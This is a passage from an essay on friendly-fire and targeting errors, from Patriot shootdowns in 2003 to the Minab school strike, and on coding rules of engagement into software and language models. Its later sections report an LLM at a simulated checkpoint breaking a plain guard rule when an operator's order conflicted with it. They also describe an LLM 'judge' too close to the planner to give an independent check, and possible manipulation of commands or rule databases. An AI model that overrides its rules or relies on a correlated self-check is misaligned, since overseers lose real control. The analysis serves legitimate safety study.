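The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, a radar-seeking missile, and damaged the battery's radar. Central Command reported no US casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. Being illuminated by radar is one of the usual indicators of hostile intent, so the pilot had a reason to fire in self-defence.

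It is less certain whether the battery was about to fire. It had locked on in preparation for firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. UPI relays a Washington Post report that the soldiers had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the console, and the system could fire without anyone there.

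Other pilots had also learned to fear Patriot. More than a few had to manoeuvre hard, drop radar-confusing chaff and call a control aircraft to get a battery to break its lock, according to a history by Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, a British commander said that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's ROE and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". According to Hawley, one change was that batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

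Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala on his way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Official accounts date his death to 2 April. *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, a user-edited Aviation Safety Network page, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which would still have been 2 April in Greenwich time.

One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units more confident, according to the Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

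In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reports what the second crew saw. He had been embedded with the battalion as a television reporter but left before the shooting, so he relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and heading for the battery itself. Pressing one button would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before the soldiers could check.

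The tactical director, the officer directing the battle from the command centre, had told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. In that mode, his order allowed the battery to fire without further human input, and it launched two missiles. According to UPI, White radioed that he had seen them and died six seconds later.

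The new safeguard depended on people treating "get ready" and "fire" as separate decisions, but the software combined them, so adding a human step to an automatic system did not guarantee a human decision about the shot. In the Post's version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which means a person did decide to fire, but on false information. An unofficial repost of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account. It also quotes the finding that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. That finding makes the F/A-18 a weaker example than the Tornado of a crew that followed its rules and still fired wrongly.

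The sources also disagree about what was on the radar. Central Command said the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The interceptor then searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could hardly reconstruct the events accurately.

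On either account, the second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same error. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases (an invented figure), two independent batteries will both be wrong once in 10,000. If the same interference deceives both, they may both be wrong as often as once in 100, and the second report then adds nothing.

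A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's formation. Its screen also changed the aircraft's symbol to that of a ballistic missile, and its crew had orders to launch. But this battery was further to the rear and had more time, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, according to Riggs. The next day the battery that had killed White saw fifteen missile symbols at once while out of contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

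An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, which Patriot operators can do by ordering the missile to destroy itself. Hawley considers the recommendation an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### Crews trained to trust the system

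In 2004, the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study the human side of the incidents. The request began when a general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. His explanation overlaps with research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

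Hawley puts most of the blame on the Army rather than on the soldiers at the consoles. After 1991 it had reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. The remaining training concentrated on rote drills, and the Army treated success in them as readiness for duty. A crew trained this way is good at carrying out an engagement but badly prepared to question one. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

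There had been repeated warnings. UPI reports that in a 1988 exercise that simulated jammed IFF and radio, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly aircraft half the time when fighters strayed into their zones. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%. Coyle told CBS News that crews in tests he oversaw between 1994 and 2001 would have shot down friendly aircraft with real missiles.

False tracks also appeared in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

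Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992 and been ignored, so he has an interest in this version of events. His paper is largely a personal account with few measurements. But the RAF Board, which had no such interest, also criticised training that taught crews to engage early and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board spread the blame more widely, finding three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems of the different services did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

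### Were the errors few?

Patriot's defenders can point out that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) said that Patriot had undoubtedly saved many lives. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, and that even a very rare failure could then lead to an accident.

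Holding fire can also do harm. In the 1991 war, a software problem led to Patriot's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Scud struck, according to a government report that Ding (2024) cites.

These are good reasons to keep Patriot, but sorties are a poor measure of whether a crew should believe the screen. Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were wrong. The sorties and the missiles can be combined in a rough formula:

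*chance that a missile symbol is real = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + sorties × misclassification rate)*

Suppose the system recognises every real missile and misclassifies one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. This error rate is invented, but the counts of 9 missiles and about 41,000 sorties come from the war. The system would then show 9 real missiles and 41 false ones, so a missile symbol would be right only 18% of the time. At one error in 10,000 sorties, it would be right 69% of the time. Software that is 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft can therefore be wrong in about four out of five missile reports when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

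The crews also deserve some credit for the low number of accidents. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, the crews must have declined to fire at nearly all of them.

An earlier simulation suggested that waiting 60 seconds before firing would have cut friendly-fire incidents by 86% without letting more hostile aircraft through, according to UPI. Friendly aircraft in the simulation strayed from their expected routes for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total, and a rule to wait before firing at aircraft would not have applied because its screen showed a missile.

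### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Getting that authorisation often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

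The U.S. Army announced revised tactics, satellite radio links for battalion command centres, and software that could better identify and classify objects. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over Patriot's main actions.

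The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But he writes that the courses had not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

He reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and crews faced something new. He gives no numbers, and his account is almost ten years old, so it cannot show how well the current software classifies aircraft. When the Army claimed improvements in 2004, its announcement included no test results. Testing aircraft classification properly is difficult because it requires simulators that load a whole battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly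 aircraft, as DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, noted in 2005.

In 2026 ARI still listed Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. It argues that brittleness, the inability to handle unusual situations, is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The F/A-18 case partly supports this. The standby order was an attempt to add oversight to a system already in the field, and it failed because the automatic mode had no separate step requiring an officer to approve the shot.

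## Does a person at the console prevent such errors?

Having a person approve each shot, an obvious remedy after accidents like those with Patriot, does not always prevent such errors. In three other cases, people made the decision and were mistaken about the target. The US cruisers *Vincennes*, in 1988, and *Gettysburg*, in 2024, shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them, and in 2026 US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran. In the *Vincennes* and Minab cases, someone else had noticed the truth or come close to it, but that did not change the decision.

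### The *Vincennes*: correct data, false reports

After Iraqi forces mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, US commanders there received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revision "clarified" their authority to act against hostile intent and emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The change made it easier for a captain to justify firing early. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Crowe's comments, the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and parts of the rules.

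The rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain who believed an aircraft was about to attack therefore did not have to identify it first. A local directive required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Bandar Abbas, the airport Iran Air Flight 655 left from, served both military and civilian aircraft, and airlines had scheduled ten flights that day. Orders for the Gulf also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be operating normally, so under these instructions an airliner could do little to show a crew it was harmless.

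Crews were supposed to test an aircraft's intentions by calling it on the radio and, if it did not answer, getting its attention another way, such as locking on with a fire-control radar. But airliners normally have no equipment to detect a radar lock, and the radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, so a failure to respond was weak evidence of hostile intent. US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft, so their crews had little experience of how an airliner responds.

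Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's data tapes allowed investigators to compare what the Aegis system recorded with what the crew said and did (times are GMT, distances in nautical miles):

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, sending the code Flight 655 had been assigned | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
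| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Announced a plan to fire at 20 miles; the task force commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
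| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots at missile launch | The captain had turned the firing key 17 seconds earlier |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's later report put it at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. The airliner fell through 7,800 feet on its way to the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

The F-14 report probably began with a console setting. The operator chose by hand which patch of sky to query for identification codes, and he left the query area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered, and the operator would then have attached its reply to the airliner.

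Investigators found the reports of a descent harder to explain. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, some 20 seconds before he turned the key. A sailor then reported a descent, although his display showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same figures on his console but did not check them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

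Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire on Aegis data alone, which implies that they mattered a good deal. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither the false F-14 identification nor the false altitude was decisive. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the plane as a possible attacker anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing on the ship during a battle and ignoring warnings.

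If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's mistakes would not have saved the airliner, because the rule, the label and the shortage of time would still have led the captain to fire. That should trouble anyone who relies on a human decision, since even the most careful captain would have had little evidence to go on. But Crowe treated the airliner's silence and its departure from Bandar Abbas as stronger evidence than they were. The steady climb was one of the few signs that the aircraft was not beginning an attack, so a captain who knew about it would have had some reason to hesitate.

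Fogarty concluded that the engagement was within the ROE, given what Rogers had been told. No one in the Navy faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But Crist ordered a correction to the directive that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

The official account has also drawn criticism. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, complained that operational tests of Aegis had lacked the stress training that might prepare operators for such a situation. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* attributes the false descent to a reused track number. It says that Rogers asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number, after Aegis had changed it to 4131. By then 4474 belonged to a distant US Navy jet that was descending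 at 450 knots.

The official timeline supports part of the explanation on the airport's history page, which is a weak source. The airliner's track number did change, and a British warship then used the old number, 4474, for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* called up the friendly aircraft's track for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, very close to the false speed in the ship's report. The timeline does not show Rogers asking for the airliner's track by its old number, so this is only a plausible explanation for some of the confusion.

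### The *Gettysburg*: a captain with unreliable instruments

On 22 December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, which has the same type of radar as the *Vincennes*, misidentified two US Navy F/A-18F jets over the Red Sea and fired at both, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. The jet it hit was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* after serving as a refuelling aircraft. Its two crew members ejected and rescuers recovered them safely, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

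The *Vincennes* had good sensor data, but the *Gettysburg*'s equipment had known problems. Air Force Times (2025) reported that Navy investigators found important systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share their positions, had "noticeably degraded" and had regular outages. The IFF system had developed several faults, and the strike group had done little about them.

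The people on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, shortly before the shooting. A missing IFF reply means little if the receiving equipment is faulty, but an operator who doesn't know about the fault may take the missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

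The captain of the *Gettysburg* had reason to fear waiting too long, because Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. His ship had been in the area for only four days. Air Force Times called the incident "five minutes of chaos", although he may have had less time than that to decide.

Investigators nevertheless found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and said that action at multiple levels could have prevented it, Task & Purpose reported. They judged him on the information he had at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. In the *Vincennes* case, by contrast, Fogarty thought Rogers had made an honest and reasonable mistake, which ROE on self-defence allow for. The *Gettysburg* case is therefore evidence that a qualified officer in charge can judge badly,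 but poor evidence that a ship can follow its rules and still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

The Navy also blamed the people around the captain. In a statement quoted by Janes, it cited too little training with the rest of the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. Dozens of people may watch a ship's screens, but they provide a second opinion only if they are willing to disagree and the captain is willing to listen.

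### Minab: a target record years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. People, not the weapon, had selected the target, and the missiles hit it. The information behind that choice was years out of date.

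By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. These officials agree that the site had once been part of a military compound and that the main US targeting database still listed it as one.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years but did not update that database.

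In the airfield example, the permission to fire became stale because the facts changed after the crew received it. At Minab, the facts had changed years before anyone approved the strike. The new approval relied on an old record, so dating the order would not have revealed the problem.

US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff plan strikes. Maven helped generate and prioritise targets, according to a Washington Post report described in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people made the final decisions about what to attack.

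Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, since the software may have worked as intended while its users depended on a check it did not perform.

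CNN's sources, by contrast, said that alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may concern different systems or different stages of the work. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether staff mainly dismissed warnings or waited for one that never came. It is also unclear whether the people who approved the strike looked at a recent image of the site, and what Maven showed them about it.

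Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, did not think old imagery was enough to explain the strike. He told The Intercept (2026) that using old imagery was common, but that an image and initial intelligence were only the start of a targeter's work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine.

The people involved were also short of time, though for a different reason from the captains at sea. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise them. If rechecking one target took an analyst two hours (an invented figure), a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. But this target was a building that had stood there for years, not something flying towards a ship. The deadline came mostly from the campaign plan, so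 commanders could have struck fewer targets on the first day and checked the rest more carefully.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead a person to act on a false output, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some Central Command staff made this second kind of error.

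The *Vincennes* crew believed one another over Aegis, which shows that trusting a machine too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. Training operators to be more suspicious of their machines might have helped the Patriot crew but made matters worse on the *Vincennes*. If CNN's sources are right, the staff preparing targets in Iran also trusted the machine too little when they overrode its warnings.

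General advice to trust machines more or less is therefore of limited use, because an operator needs to know whether a particular output is reliable at that moment. A sailor on the *Gettysburg* would have needed to know that IFF was faulty, and a planner in the Iran campaign would have needed to know that a database entry was years old. Engineers can help by displaying this information next to the target. After the *Vincennes* incident, Crowe recommended a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and better ways to separate crucial information from the rest.

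Accident investigations can show how automation bias works, but not how common it is or how often a crew would catch a mistake. They mostly cover cases that ended badly, and an operator who correctly ignores a false alarm may leave no record. To measure the effect, researchers must give comparable operators the same task with and without a machine that is sometimes wrong, and count the errors in each group.

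### When people do catch the error

People sometimes catch errors in time. After White's death, Patriot officers who saw fifteen false missile symbols refused to fire at any of them. The captain of the frigate *Sides* judged Flight 655 to be no threat because of its course, the lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. Two of his sailors recognised the aircraft as a regular civilian flight and, according to one of them, told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

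The crew of the *Sides* had an easier decision, because the airliner was not flying straight at their ship and they were not fighting gunboats. But Rogers had tactical command of the *Sides*, and its crew's judgment, which could have corrected his own, never reached him. An officer on the *Vincennes* also stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the crew continued to treat it as an F-14.

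Rogers was not reckless. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored the warnings, but he waited until it was about 12 miles away. That gained him more than a minute, but waiting helps only if better information arrives, and on the *Vincennes* the information got worse. More warnings went unanswered, and Rogers received the false report that the aircraft was descending.

These cases suggest that a person may recognise something the criteria left out, such as a familiar civilian flight or a football pitch beside a supposed military building. A person can also hold fire when the rules would allow a shot. Both require some information from outside the faulty source and enough time to act on it. Someone who sees only a label reading "hostile" or "military compound" and has a few seconds to approve it can do little more than repeat the system's error.

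The person who notices the error is also often not the one who decides. The analyst saw in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, that the site in Minab had changed, so neither perception nor a shortage of time was the problem at that stage. The observation needed to reach the targeting database and trigger a response there, such as suspending the target until someone had checked it.

Software could help with that. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Such a tool could catch some outdated targets faster than any human staff could. But it would have missed the school if it had searched only the main database. If it had found the 2019 note, someone would still have had to stop and read the warning.

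## Can rules of engagement be written as code or given to a language model?

People still have to apply the ROE when software only flags an old database entry. Some engineers want software to check each proposed action against the rules and block it if it breaks one, and have proposed using logical constraints, language models and signed legal clauses. All of these can in principle catch a shot that the text of a rule forbids, but there is much less evidence that any can detect when the text no longer suits the situation.

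### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the best-known early design, the "ethical governor", and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It holds the law of armed conflict and the ROE as two lists of constraints. Prohibitions state when the robot must not fire, and obligations state when its orders require it to fire. The test has this form:

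*permission to fire = no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies*

If a prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack, whatever its tactical value. The robot also holds fire when no rule covers the case, as a commander would under the Sanremo scheme.

Arkin claimed that such a machine might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. According to Schieman, Arkin cited a US Army mental health survey in which troops back from Iraq showed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Arkin argued that since soldiers often break the law, a robot would only have to break it less often. It would feel no anger, fear or frustration, and it could carry better sensors and make more cautious judgments about collateral harm.

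The *Vincennes* case gives this claim some support. A governor that took the airliner's altitude directly from Aegis would not have relied on the crew's false report of a descent. But a governor would probably not have saved the Tornado, because it would have used the same missile classification as the Patriot crew and found no rule against firing.

Schieman also thinks Arkin's comparison undervalues soldiers. With rare exceptions, he writes, soldiers who break the law can understand what it requires, and machines have generally lacked that ability.

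### Why rules are hard to translate

Rules vary in how specific they are. Schieman's example of a fully specific rule is an instruction to a simple computer: if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right. Anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. "Treat people with respect" covers countless situations. Legal rules range from very specific to very abstract, and a programmer has to handle each kind correctly. The programmer also has to distinguish rules that permit something from rules that require or forbid it. A program that treated the *Vincennes* captain's permission to fire at 20 miles as an instruction would have fired at that range.

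The same words can also mean different things. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule can be very strict or very loose, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Social norms partly determine that standard, and they differ between communities.

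A machine must also reconcile its rules with one another and with the whole situation. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. But in counter-insurgency campaigns, ROE have often allowed troops to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be providing medical care. Schieman explains that this was partly because such vehicles were often used to recover weapons and intelligence from the scene of a fight. The rules alone do not determine how to weigh the presence of a wounded passenger against the presence of weapons.

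Schieman has some sympathy with the objection that a machine need not understand rules if it behaves as they require, but he worries about machines that learn lawful behaviour from examples. Such a machine might learn something very close to "never target civilians", with exceptions that nobody chose and nobody can see. It might also do well only on cases that resemble its training data. He treats this as partly an empirical question, and tests of language models now provide some evidence.

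### A language model at the checkpoint

Recent designs keep the rules as text or data that software can search. In some, the software only advises. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, describe a chat assistant that helps an operator find an eligible target, taking ROE and standard procedures into account. They insist that a person make the final decision.

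A knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, can show the operator which rules apply. It might link a rule to an area, a type of target and the officer who can authorise an exception. When the operator selects a vehicle, the software follows these links and lists the relevant rules. But it can list only rules that someone has linked, and the vehicle must still be identified correctly. Anneken and colleagues illustrate the identification problem with a fishing boat that an image classifier could not clearly identify as civilian or military. A heat map showed that a harpoon on board had wrongly raised the score for "military", so an operator could discount the harpoon.

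In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, April 2026), a language model has a larger role, directing drones, ground vehicles and robots at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. It works under 30 rules: ten ROE, ten on workflow and ten on what each machine can do.

When a command arrives, the software selects the three rules whose wording most resembles it. The language model receives these rules along with the position and status of each machine and returns a list of orders. A second model, the "JudgeLLM", checks the orders against the rules before the machines carry them out. Afterwards it uses the machines' reports to check whether the intended action took place.

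The researchers gave the same ten commands to four small open models running on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They scored each mission with a strict method, which required every action and every rule to be exactly right, and a lenient "hybrid" method, which relied on the judge's overall verdict. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands under both methods and was the fastest, averaging 4.17 seconds from command to completed action. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80% on the lenient method and 70% on the strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested conflicts with policy.

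One command in that category was to send all machines to the east gate immediately, although a rule required at least one machine at every gate. Some models obeyed the command and left the other gates unguarded. So a model can fail to apply a plain rule when an operator's order contradicts it.

Gemma's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that failed a quarter of all commands would still pass ten independent ones about 6% of the time. The paper also gives Gemma an F1-score of 0.95. F1 combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are no errors, so 0.95 is hard to reconcile with a perfect record. With ten commands, a single error could produce that score.

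The judge is the same underlying model with a different prompt, so it provides little independent confirmation. If the model applies a rule wrongly when it writes the orders, it may make the same mistake when it checks them. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile had a similar weakness.

Selecting rules by their wording is also risky because the rule that matters may share few words with the command. In the paper's example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the model received an inspection procedure, a rule on identifying people and a rule on restricted zones, but not the rules on confirmed hostile intent and ambiguous intent.

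None of the ten commands called for force, so the experiment mostly measured whether the models could keep four gates covered. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits sensor noise and enemy interference, and that an attacker might manipulate the commands or corrupt the rule database.

### What two of the rules leave open

One of the checkpoint's ROE forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another reads: "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." Both are sensible instructions for a sentry. A programmer who wants to turn them into code must first settle several questions, and the answers in this table are invented:

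| Wording | What the programmer must decide | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile intent" | Which measurable behaviour stands for it | A car crosses the stop line at more than 10 metres per second after a warning |
| "Confirmed" | How much evidence is enough, and for how long | Two sensors agree for two seconds |
| "Sensor evidence" | Whether two cameras that feed the same classifier count as two sensors | They count as one |
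| "Ambiguous" | Where ambiguity begins and ends | Some sign of intent, but no confirmation |
| "Defensive monitoring" | Whether a robot may block the road | It may |
| No wording | When a confirmation expires | When the car brakes |

The choices affect one another. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in four seconds. If the system takes two seconds to confirm intent and another 4.17 seconds to plan and act, Gemma's average, a bomber would reach the gate first. The programmer could shorten the confirmation period, but the system would then be more likely to classify a driver whose brakes have failed as hostile.

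The rules can also leave a gap. Suppose the software scores hostile intent from 0 to 1, and the programmer treats 0.9 and above as confirmed and anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as ambiguous. At 0.8, one rule forbids force and the other gives no instruction. Even a score of 0.95 only removes the prohibition and does not require the system to fire. In Arkin's governor, an obligation would still have to apply before the system could fire.

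Another rule in the set limits the system to observing and reporting when noncombatants are suspected to be present. A child in the back seat of a suicide bomber's car would trigger this rule, and it is unclear from the text whether confirmed hostile intent overrides it. None of the 30 rules covers self-defence, which the Sanremo scheme requires in every set.

A language model would still have to answer these questions in each case, and a slightly different description of the same car might produce a different answer.

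### Rules as signed legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant to make explicit both the wording of a coded rule and the responsibility for it. A defence force would first register each autonomous system in a record that ties it to the force and to a named accountable officer. Planners would then write the mission plan as an ordinary order and add programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule in code that states a condition, the act permitted or forbidden and any notice required.

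A legal officer reviews the clauses, and the approving officer signs them cryptographically. The ROE and the commander's intent go through the same process. Before the system acts, a component called the "legal interlock" checks the proposed action against the clauses and allows it, denies it or refers it to an officer. On a physical machine, a dedicated chip can enforce the decision.

The paper's worked example, Operation ACME VIGIL, is fictional and involves no weapon. A search-and-rescue drone flies over alpine terrain with four clauses loaded on its chip, and the chip blocks any manoeuvre outside them. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among the open questions.

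AULA's most convincing feature is its record-keeping. After an accident, investigators could see which version of a rule was in force, who had approved it and what data the system had relied on. According to Riggs, investigators of the F/A-18 shooting had no such recordings.

But a signature proves only that someone approved a clause. Whoever writes a clause on hostile intent would still have to answer the questions in the table above. The paper says that the "commander's judgment is applied to each engagement", but the interlock would apply a condition the commander had approved earlier. That condition may be as outdated as the target record at Minab was when officers approved the strike.

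AULA can also require several officers' interlocks to agree before the system uses force. This would prevent one compromised component from authorising an attack, but not a mistake that arises when all the interlocks apply the same clause to the same wrong data.

### How language models score

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one of several tests of language models on military rules, uses 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on ROE, the law of war and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The correct answer to one question, on self-defence, is that force may be more intense than the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what is required.

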